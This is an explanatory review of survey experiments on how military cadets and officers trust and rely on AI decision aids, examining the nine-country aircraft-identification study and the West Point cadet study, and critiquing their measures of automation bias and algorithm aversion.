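# Survey experiments on military officers' trust in AI decision aids

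## What the studies ask, and whom they ask

An AI decision aid is software that makes recommendations a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use them to identify aircraft, find targets and compare courses of action. Over the past few years, a small number of researchers have surveyed cadets and officers, and run experiments with them, to learn when they would follow or overrule the software.

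The plainest case is air defence, where an officer in a warship's operations room watches an unknown aircraft approach. The software identifies it as hostile, and the officer has a few seconds to accept the identification and fire, or to reject it and wait. Fortune (2024) reported that US sailors under Houthi missile fire in the Red Sea have had only seconds for such decisions. Crews still get them wrong, as on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft mistakenly targeted the jet, according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not mention an AI aid in its preliminary account, but someone using an aid that identifies aircraft would face the same choice.

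### Decision aids in service

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, is the most prominent aid now in use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The system combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources; Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target on the user's screen. When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. A person therefore accepts or rejects the software's output at least twice, when judging what the object in the box is and when choosing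 how to attack it. Large language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 by January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of that growth came during the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, averaging about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. Former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the AI systems had largely done what their makers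 programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, list aids that other armed forces use. The Israeli military has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, and Ukraine uses Delta and Kropyva to combine and search battlefield data. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each target that Lavender produced. Kahn and her co-authors think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made much of the decision to rely on the software before operators reviewed any targets, and a survey of individual officers would miss that part of the decision.

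### Two ways to be wrong

Trust is easily confused with reliance. Trust is the expectation that a system will perform reliably, an attitude that a person states or a researcher infers. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's recommendation. An officer may distrust an aid but follow it because orders or time pressure leave no alternative, or may trust an aid but never use it.

The literature does not always distinguish trust as an attitude from the act of using a technology. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, combines them by defining trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform as expected. The respondents read descriptions of AI systems and rated each on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. They did not decide whether to use any of the systems, so the results concern trust as an attitude.

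Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. It usually takes one of two forms. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when an officer fires at an airliner that the system has identified as a missile. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a real missile gets through undetected. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that following it would give better results.

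Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both cost lives. In Iraq in 2003, two of eleven launches by the US Army's Patriot air-defence system brought down allied aircraft, by Breaking Defense's count. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe as a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) pair the two systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* because they find a bias towards the machine in the Army's handling of Patriot and towards the human in the Navy's handling of Aegis.

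Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the respondent followed it. The labels here come from Kahn and colleagues' 2026 study.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias (commission) | Correct rejection |

Real operations seldom reveal both the correct answer and the advice an officer received. On the first day of the war in Iran, a bomb hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that US investigators hold the US responsible. The outcome alone doesn't show whether an officer followed a wrong recommendation, overrode a right one or had none. In an experiment, the researcher chooses both the correct answer and the advice, and so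 can tell these cases apart.

The labels are less precise than the definitions, though. A respondent who keeps a first answer despite correct advice may distrust the algorithm or may just feel sure of the answer, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two. Similarly, the automation-bias cell can include someone who follows an aid with an excellent record on the one occasion when it errs, which is a mistake but not necessarily unreasonable. The table leaves out errors of omission because a person can only follow or reject advice they have received.

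### Why a trust score needs an accuracy figure

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an officer working alone is right in 70. If the officer accepts every recommendation, 10 decisions will be wrong, all counted as automation bias, but ignoring the aid would lead to 30 errors, so high trust is the better policy here. If the aid's accuracy falls to 50 in 100, the same officer with the same trust will make 50 errors and would do better alone. The officer's score on a trust questionnaire would be the same in both situations.

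Sometimes humans should hardly intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

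A single accuracy figure can still mislead, because the likelihood that a warning is correct depends on how rare the threat is. An analysis published by Brookings cites a Pentagon advisory panel's finding that in the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A system that caught all nine attacks and mislabeled only one friendly sortie in a thousand would raise 41 false alarms alongside 9 true ones, so about four warnings in five would be wrong. An officer who had heard only that the system was 99.9% accurate would have good reason to trust it, even though firing on its warnings alone would usually mean firing on friendly aircraft.

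Reliability also changes with the condition of the equipment. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the sailors on watch did not know their system for telling friend from foe was not working. A good record does not make calibration easier either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

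Most public figures on Maven concern speed and staffing. According to CSIS, about 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison does not show what share of Maven's recommendations were right. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war. Without knowing how often Maven is right, an outsider who learned that most officers trusted it could not tell whether that trust was justified.

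### The respondents

Academy cadets are undergraduates at a military college. Those at the US Military Academy at West Point take basic military training and classes on warfare alongside an ordinary degree subject. When they graduate, they join the Army as second lieutenants, its lowest officer rank. The cadets Kahn and colleagues tested were between 21 and 26. Cadets are useful to researchers because they are the next generation of officers, but they have not yet led troops as officers.

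In the United States, reserve officer cadets attend civilian universities, train part-time in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, and graduate with a commission at the same rank as academy cadets. Despite the name, many go on to full-time service. They spend their days among civilian students, so they have been less immersed in military life than academy cadets.

Field-grade officers hold the middle ranks, from major to colonel in an army, and typically have at least a decade of service. They run staffs and command battalions and brigades. War colleges teach experienced officers of about this level, and many future generals and admirals attend them. The officers in Lushenko's sample were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and most were between 36 and 55. Lushenko argues that such officers may be inclined to distrust AI because military organisations tend to be wary of technology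 that threatens established missions. Political leaders may require officers to adopt AI, but the officers have latitude over how to develop it, train people on it and fit it into units.

These groups would use an AI aid in different roles. A lieutenant two years out of West Point might have to personally accept or reject an identification the aid makes. A colonel is more likely to decide which recommendations subordinates may act on and how much they must check first. The two groups could therefore give the same answer to a question about trust and might still act differently, and one group's answers are a poor substitute for the other's.

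### The instruments

Researchers have used three main instruments. In an advice task, respondents answer a question, such as whether a pictured aircraft is friendly or hostile, then receive a recommendation and may change their answer. The share of trials in which they change it is called the switching rate and is a measure of reliance. In a randomised scenario, respondents read about an AI system whose details vary randomly between respondents, then rate their trust in it or support for it. In an opinion questionnaire, all respondents answer the same questions about AI.

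The first two are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a scenario so that they can attribute a difference in answers to the difference between versions. Two common forms are the vignette, a short story with a few changing details, and the conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once and estimates the effect of each. Lushenko varied nine features, including the system's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilian deaths. A questionnaire with no random variation can show how common an opinion is in the sample, but it provides much weaker evidence of what caused that opinion.

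Only the advice task measures whether people act on a recommendation, and even there the danger is imaginary. Scenarios and questionnaires measure what people say about systems they have not used. The two kinds of measure can give different results. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets and young civilians had almost the same scores on a scale of trust in AI, but the cadets changed their answers much less often after receiving advice.

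### How little military evidence there is

Most experiments on attitudes to military technology have sampled the general public, and many concern drones. Lushenko found little systematic evidence on what soldiers think of AI, and even less on what they think of its use in decisions about whether to go to war. There is less evidence again on how soldiers behave when they use AI. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues described their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They tested 236 cadets at one academy, at a time when the number of people using Maven was rising towards 100,000.

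The fieldwork was also done some time before the studies were published. Lushenko surveyed the war-college officers in October 2023, and the cadets took their test in May 2025, nine months before the war in Iran began. Neither group had seen American forces use AI to help strike hundreds of targets a day. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers of other services, and officers in mid-career or later, who include many of the people now working in targeting cells and ships' operations rooms.

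## The nine-country experiment on familiarity with AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more or less. About 9,000 members of the public in nine countries took the same aircraft test that West Point cadets would take in 2025. People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on an algorithm's advice most often. Those with almost no background did so less often, as did those with the most.

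The experiment measured reliance. It also included a short questionnaire on trust, whose results do not line up neatly with the behaviour.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the survey in 2022, released a preprint in 2023 and published the article in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, and Kahn later led the West Point study. The samples were representative of adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and of city dwellers in China and Russia. All nine governments had published a national AI strategy, and the countries differ in political system, region and investment in AI.

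Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public for several reasons. Earlier work on automation bias had mostly studied pilots or used narrow samples. Surveys of the public had already helped scholars of war and peace, for example in studying whether voters punish leaders who back down from a threat. Experts' prior training could complicate comparisons between countries. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research that found little difference in quality between the decisions of experts and those of ordinary people. That argument is weaker for a skill that armed forces deliberately teach, and Horowitz and Kahn recommend that later studies look at people who work in national security.

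### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Respondents had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed three features to check: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds, with a clear picture and no time limit. After each round, they learned whether their answer was right.

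Respondents then completed ten test rounds, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden, so even a careful respondent could not always work out the answer.

After each first answer, a "team member" offered a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn randomised three things about it:

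- whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm;
- whether that adviser had gone through extensive testing and training for these conditions, or was still in testing and training;
- whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

Besides these eight kinds of advice, the experiment had a control version. In it, respondents learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

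Kahn and colleagues reproduce a sample screen in which a human analyst, still in training, has identified the aircraft as friendly. The screen also shows the respondent's own earlier answer, "friendly", and a prompt for a final answer. The respondent has no reason to switch because the adviser agrees, but such rounds still count in the switching rate.

The public found the task very hard. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, while random guessing would average 2.5. Most of them therefore had little reason to trust their own judgment, even before they faced a time limit and obscured pictures. This matters for interpreting the results that follow, because taking advice from a well-tested system is sensible for someone who is close to guessing.

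### The AI background index

Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance. The main one was that the relationship between background in AI and reliance on it would be nonlinear. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people with a little exposure to over-rely on it because they had more confidence in the technology than their understanding justified. People with greater expertise would know its limits, and their reliance would level off.

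To place people along this range, they built an AI background index, a score from 0 to 1 with three parts. Familiarity is whether a person has heard of AI from friends or the news, follows AI news closely, or has studied or worked with it. Experience covers programming, the use of everyday applications such as search engines, translation sites and self-driving cars, and whether the person recognises that they use AI. Knowledge is the score on two quiz questions, one on which of several statements about AI are correct and the other on the main types of machine learning.

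Familiarity and experience each make up 40% of the index, and knowledge makes up 20%. A person who scores 0.25 on familiarity, 0.30 on experience and 0.25 on knowledge gets 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.05, or 0.27 overall. Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge less weight because only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions entirely right.

Most scores were low, with a median of about 0.20 and three quarters of respondents below about 0.31. A "middling" background in this study therefore means a low score, typical of someone who has heard about AI in the news and uses a few applications that contain it. The survey dates from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The list of applications includes customer-support chatbots and voice assistants but no general-purpose language model, so someone with an average score then would have had quite different contact with AI from someone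 with the same score now.

### How often people switched

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the switching rate at each level of background for the rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm, holding age, gender, education, political ideology and other characteristics at their averages. They did this for the index and for each of its parts.

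| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four show the same shape, and familiarity produces the biggest rise. The effect is modest. Each respondent saw between four and five recommendations from an algorithm, so the five-point rise in the whole index means roughly one extra changed answer for every five people.

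The features that Horowitz and Kahn randomised had effects of similar or smaller size, but random assignment makes the evidence for them stronger. Describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and describing a human analyst the same way raised it by 1.6. In the harder rounds, switching was 3.5 points higher with an algorithm's advice and 4.1 points higher with a human's. The harder rounds always came second, so some of that increase could reflect fatigue or practice.

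Respondents who had done well in practice relied less on advice and paid more attention to how much testing the algorithm had gone through, which is a rough form of calibration. Each additional practice aircraft they got right was associated with a drop of 1.1 percentage points in how often they switched their answers on an algorithm's advice. Those who had got none right switched over 25% of the time, and those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time. The perfect scorers switched in about 20% of rounds with the tested algorithm and 16% with the one still in testing, while the description made hardly any difference to the poorest scorers.

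It is harder to tell whether people preferred the algorithm or the human. They switched most often for the human when the adviser was well tested, but more for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people prefer a half-trained machine to a half-trained person. The preprint's overall estimate that AI advice raises switching by 4.5 points is misleading, because the regression covers all 90,160 rounds, including the control rounds, in which nobody could switch. Control rounds make up about a fifth of the rounds without AI advice. Even if people had followed humans and algorithms equally often, at 23%, the control rounds would have lowered the average without AI to about 18%, which accounts for practically the whole gap.

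The findings on trust are also more mixed than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. Respondents rated seven statements, such as that AI is exciting, sinister or more accurate than humans. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with warmer attitudes are more likely to take an algorithm's recommendation. They also found that the description of testing made a real difference only to people whose trust was above the median. But in the regression with the background index, the coefficient on sentiment towards AI is negative, at −0.274, and only marginally significant. Unless higher scores on that scale mean colder attitudes, people who liked AI switched slightly less after controlling for their background, which casts doubt on using trust questionnaires to predict reliance.

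### Where the curve turns

The rates in the table come from a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of switching, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a respondent switches. With B for the background index, the part of the preprint's equation that matters here is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

The positive first term raises switching as background grows. The negative squared term is tiny at low scores but grows faster, so switching eventually starts to fall. Horowitz and Kahn do not report the score at which the curve peaks, but their coefficients put it at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. They published the rates at zero, the peak and 1.00. The other rates below are calculated from the same equation, starting from their estimate of 20% at a score of zero.

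| Index score | Where it falls in the sample | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median | 23% |
| 0.31 | Third quartile | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.83 | Just under the highest score | 20% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary statistics | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

At least three quarters of the respondents were on the rising side of the fitted curve. If the scores were normally distributed, with the reported mean of 0.23 and standard deviation of 0.15, about one respondent in ten would lie beyond the peak. By that estimate, which is rough because the real distribution is skewed, all the data for the downward slope come from roughly 900 people.

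The 16% figure is an extrapolation to a score of 1.00, which no respondent reached. The preprint gives the highest score as 0.86 in its summary statistics and 0.90 elsewhere, and the equation gives about 19% at either score. The fitted curve drops below its starting point only at scores above 0.83, and hardly anyone can have scored that high. So the data give little support to the idea that the best-informed people rely on AI less than people who know nothing about it. They are compatible with the weaker claim that these two groups rely on it about equally and people in between rely on it somewhat more.

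The published abstract is closer to this weaker claim. It describes aversion at the lowest level of experience, then automation bias, then a levelling off, and does not mention a fall below the starting point.

A simpler plot in the preprint fits that wording better than the equation does. It shows the average switching rate at each level of background, without any controls. The rate peaks much earlier in this plot, around the median and mean scores of 0.20 and 0.22, then declines and flattens out above 0.31. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference between the plot and the equation to the control variables, the adjustment for country and the clustered standard errors. The first two can move a curve, but clustered standard errors change only the margin of error around it.

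The squared term is a more likely cause. On the log-odds scale, it makes the curve a parabola, which is symmetric and never levels off. If reliance climbs quickly, dips and then stays flat, the best-fitting parabola will put its peak in the wrong place and keep descending at the far end. The equation therefore can't test the third stage of the hypothesis, in which reliance levels off.

### Why a squared term is not enough

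The squared term is statistically significant, at about 2.4 times its standard error. This shows only that a parabola fits better than a straight line, although researchers often take it as proof that a relationship rises and then falls.

Suppose switching rose from 20% at a score of zero to 25% at a score of 0.3, then stayed at 25% at all higher scores. A straight line would fit badly because it would keep rising where the data are flat. A parabola would follow the early rise more closely and then turn down, and with tens of thousands of observations its squared term could easily be statistically significant. The fitted curve would then show a decline among experts that does not exist.

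Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, described this problem in *Two Lines* (2018) and proposed a different test. It splits the data at one point and fits one straight line to the people below it and another to the people above. The pattern counts as a rise and fall only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and each slope is individually significant. A fixed procedure sets the split, so the researcher cannot choose a convenient point, and it gives more of the data to whichever side has the weaker evidence.

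The preprint's evidence for a decline is the squared term and the plot of average rates. The plot is some evidence, because it shows reliance dropping between the median and the third quartile, where there are plenty of respondents. Simonsohn's two-lines test might well find a significant fall if it split the sample near 0.2, but a split near 0.42 would leave far fewer people on the right-hand side. The test needs only the existing data, so this would be easy to settle.

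Missing answers could also distort the lower end of the curve. Respondents received advice from an algorithm in 39,903 rounds, but the regressions with the background index use only 26,214 of them, probably because many respondents skipped the question on political ideology or answered "don't know" to some of the statements about AI. People who have no opinion on whether AI is dangerous or exciting probably often know the least about it, and the first stage of the hypothesis describes the aversion of that group.

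Background in AI was also not randomly assigned. People with high scores may differ from people with low scores in curiosity, confidence, or how carefully they answer surveys. Someone hurrying through the questionnaire might tick few of the boxes about AI, score near zero, and stick with most first answers because that takes the least thought. This would look like algorithm aversion among people who know little about AI. The controls for age, education and gender remove some such differences, but they could not remove differences in how carefully people answered.

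### Switching and automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn describe the middle of the curve as automation bias, but the curve plots switching, which includes both correct use of the aid and automation bias.

In 100 rounds with advice, the respondent's first answer would be right 53 times if it were as accurate as the average in practice. The nine versions of a round seem to have come up about equally often, so the advice would be right half the time and would contradict the first answer in about 50 rounds. The respondent would be right in roughly 26 or 27 of these, and the advice in 23 or 24. A person who always followed the advice would therefore switch in about 50 rounds, more than half of them for the worse. So even at the peak of the curve, a switching rate of 25% means that people switched in about half of the disagreements, assuming that they seldom switched when the adviser agreed with them.

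Two people who each switch 20 times have the same switching rate, even if one makes 15 corrections and 5 errors and the other makes 5 corrections and 15 errors. The first is using the aid well, and the second would do better without it. A decline in the switching rate from 25% to 19% among people with more background could therefore mean that they reject more bad advice or more good advice.

It is also unclear how much reliance would have been right. The aid was no more accurate than a coin toss, so by that standard any reliance was too much. But respondents couldn't have known this, because they received no feedback after the practice rounds, and in some conditions they were told that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing. It was reasonable for someone who had just got two out of five practice aircraft right to defer to a system described that way.

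A figure in the preprint's appendix covers the rounds in which switching answers changed whether the respondent was right, and shows the share in which the switch corrected a wrong answer. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, that share rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. Someone who guessed at first and then switched whenever the aid disagreed would get 50%. The increase suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling when to follow the aid. This is the study's best evidence that expertise improves calibration, but it is thin because few respondents had a strong background in AI and the figure includes only those of them who had done poorly in practice.

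Medical researchers have measured automation bias more directly than a switching rate can, by giving people wrong advice and measuring how far their accuracy falls. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Their experience was with mammograms, not AI, and it reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

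### The Dunning–Kruger explanation

Horowitz and Kahn explain their curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The effect is named after Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who published their experiments in 1999 as *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour and asked them how well they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd.

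That result has no hump, because the weakest students overrated themselves the most but did not rate themselves above the best students. The shape Horowitz and Kahn have in mind comes from a later paper they cite, *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning. In that study, volunteers learned to diagnose invented diseases from lists of symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose quickly, well ahead of their accuracy. Their confidence then levelled off while their accuracy partly caught up, and later rose again. This pattern accounts for a surge in confidence among people with a little knowledge and a levelling off afterwards, but it does not predict that confidence will end up below where it began.

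Psychologists disagree about how much of the original effect is real. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that two ordinary facts could produce most of it, even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging themselves. First, any test score is partly luck, so the people at the bottom include some who had a bad day, and their estimates of themselves will look inflated even if they judge their own ability accurately. Second, most people at every level think they are somewhat better than average, which is a large error for those at the bottom and a small one for those near the top. In a 2020 paper on 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used methods that avoid these problems and found little of the effect.

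On the other side, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests with several thousand people and published the results in 2021. A model in which weaker performers are worse at noticing their own mistakes fitted the data better than one in which everyone is equally good at it. Chance and general optimism probably create a good part of the classic graph, but there is probably also a smaller real difference in self-knowledge.

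This argument doesn't cast doubt on the curve itself. The artefact arises because the same noisy test score is used both as the measure of a person's skill and as part of the measure of how far the person misjudges that skill. Switching and the background index are separate measurements, so chance error in one does not carry over into the other.

The overconfidence explanation is weaker because the experiment did not ask respondents to estimate their own quiz scores. Showing overconfidence requires measuring both how much people think they know and how much they actually know. The closest substitute would be to compare self-reported familiarity with quiz results and see whether people who claimed a lot and knew little switched their answers the most. The large hump for self-reported familiarity and the small one for tested knowledge would fit overconfidence, but neither establishes it.

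Overconfidence could also make people rely on AI less. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also starts from the Dunning–Kruger effect, and predicts that people who overrate their own skill at a task will rely on AI less because they see no need for help. This is compatible with the earlier prediction, which concerns overconfidence in one's understanding of AI rather than in one's ability to do the task. An officer could be overconfident in both ways, and the Dunning–Kruger effect alone doesn't predict which would affect reliance more.

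### Later evidence on the curve

No one appears to have repeated the nine-country survey since 2022. In 2026, Kahn and colleagues compared the West Point cadets with the survey's 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They weighted the index's three parts equally and added the subject of a person's degree, so the scores are not interchangeable with the originals.

Their regression addresses the weakness in the switching rate by including only easier rounds in which an algorithm gave wrong advice, 870 in all from cadets and civilians together. Background in AI did not predict who would follow that advice (the coefficient was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.116). But this was a weak test of the curve, because the regression fitted a straight line, with no squared term, and a line fitted to a hump can come out flat. The estimate was also imprecise. If the index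 is in units of standard deviation there, as the size of the standard errors suggests, the original curve would predict a coefficient of about 0.06 to 0.08 for people with near-average scores. The result fits that prediction about as well as it fits no relationship.

Research outside the military gives the levelling off little support. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science judged security recommendations that they were told came from either a person or an AI. Expertise in machine learning made no difference to their answers, though students who knew more about security agreed with the recommendations more often. The sample was far too small to detect a difference of five points, so this is at most a hint, but it raises the possibility that knowledge of the job matters more than knowledge of AI, as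 practice accuracy did in the aircraft task.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, people solved reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT and then estimated their scores. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overrate themselves the most, shrank or disappeared. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that the people who knew most about AI were the most overconfident. If expertise cures overconfidence, people at the top of the curve should show the opposite. But the participants were judging work they had produced with a chatbot, and had no separate recommendation to accept or reject.

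*Beyond the Steeper Curve* offers a reason why the older psychology may not apply well to AI use. A novice's unaided essay usually reads like a novice's, which gives the writer some clue to their own ability. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks expert, which removes that clue. This applies more to an officer who receives a finished plan from a language model than to the aircraft task, where people answer before they see the advice.

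The curve matters most for training. If it describes how a person changes while learning about AI, a brief introductory course could take officers from wariness to over-reliance, and a longer one would be needed to reduce that over-reliance. Horowitz was more hopeful after the cadet study, telling Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could be effective. We can't tell from the nine-country data which view is right, because the data compare different people at one moment instead of following people as they learn. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign officers to no course, a short course or a long one, give them all the aircraft task, and count separately the good and bad advice they followed.

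## The same task given to West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 young people from the nine-country survey. The cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often, though the researchers did not randomise who received military training. They measured reliance from the answers people changed during the task, and trust in AI with a questionnaire afterwards.

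The gap in reliance is probably real. But the published percentages understate how often both groups followed wrong advice, and the figures for rejecting correct advice seem to measure something else. The design also cannot show that education made the cadets more careful.

### The cadets and the civilians

The cadets were all taking SS307, an introductory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey, taking a median of 12 minutes. They received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Because SS307 is compulsory at West Point, the 529 were a fair cross-section of cadets by field of study, but the 236 who completed the survey were volunteers.

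Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared the cadets with everyone in the earlier survey who was 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups were similar in age, at about 22 on average, but differed in other ways.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year surveyed | 2025 | 2022 |
| Recruited from | One American academy | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
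| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| AI knowledge score | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Trust in AI | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, for example because the pressure of battle makes officers more willing to hand decisions to software. The second was that cadets would show less, because their training teaches them to question software. The third was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion. They expected this whichever of the first two was right, since people who over-trust an aid don't reject its good advice, and people with calibrated trust use it as intended.

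### The published results

The main comparison covers the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reported automation bias in 3.9% of the cadets' rounds and 9.0% of the civilians', and algorithm aversion in 44.4% and 45.1%, respectively. They concluded that the second hypothesis was right and the third was not. Cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice, but no more willing to accept correct advice.

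The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and trained and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference to either group. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with an algorithm and 6.1% with an analyst, and civilians in 12.1% and 11.1%.

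Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin connect the cadets' response to "justified confidence", West Point's term for expecting no more of a system than its accuracy supports. The response was sensible given the description, but the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the one described as still in testing. The cadets were therefore matching their reliance to what they had been told about the adviser rather than to its actual performance. Horowitz and Kahn had found that the description mattered mainly to people who did well in practice, so the cadets' sensitivity to testing may come from being good at the task.

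The summary tables put the switching rate at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. It is not clear which pair is right. In both, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves. The rates for tested and untested advisers belong to the lower set, so they may be about half the true values.

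*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared two months after the cadet study, also tested military personnel. It found strong algorithm aversion among 2,015 Israeli personnel, according to its abstract as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

### What the cadets thought of AI

After the aircraft task, both groups responded to seven statements about AI. The figures below are net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

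| Statement about AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| On balance, it is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

The two groups had nearly the same overall trust score because their differences on individual statements cancel out. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI and less inclined to find it sinister, but they were also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful of its accuracy. The statement about accuracy is the most relevant to whether to follow advice, and it had the second-widest gap, after the statement about whether AI is sinister.

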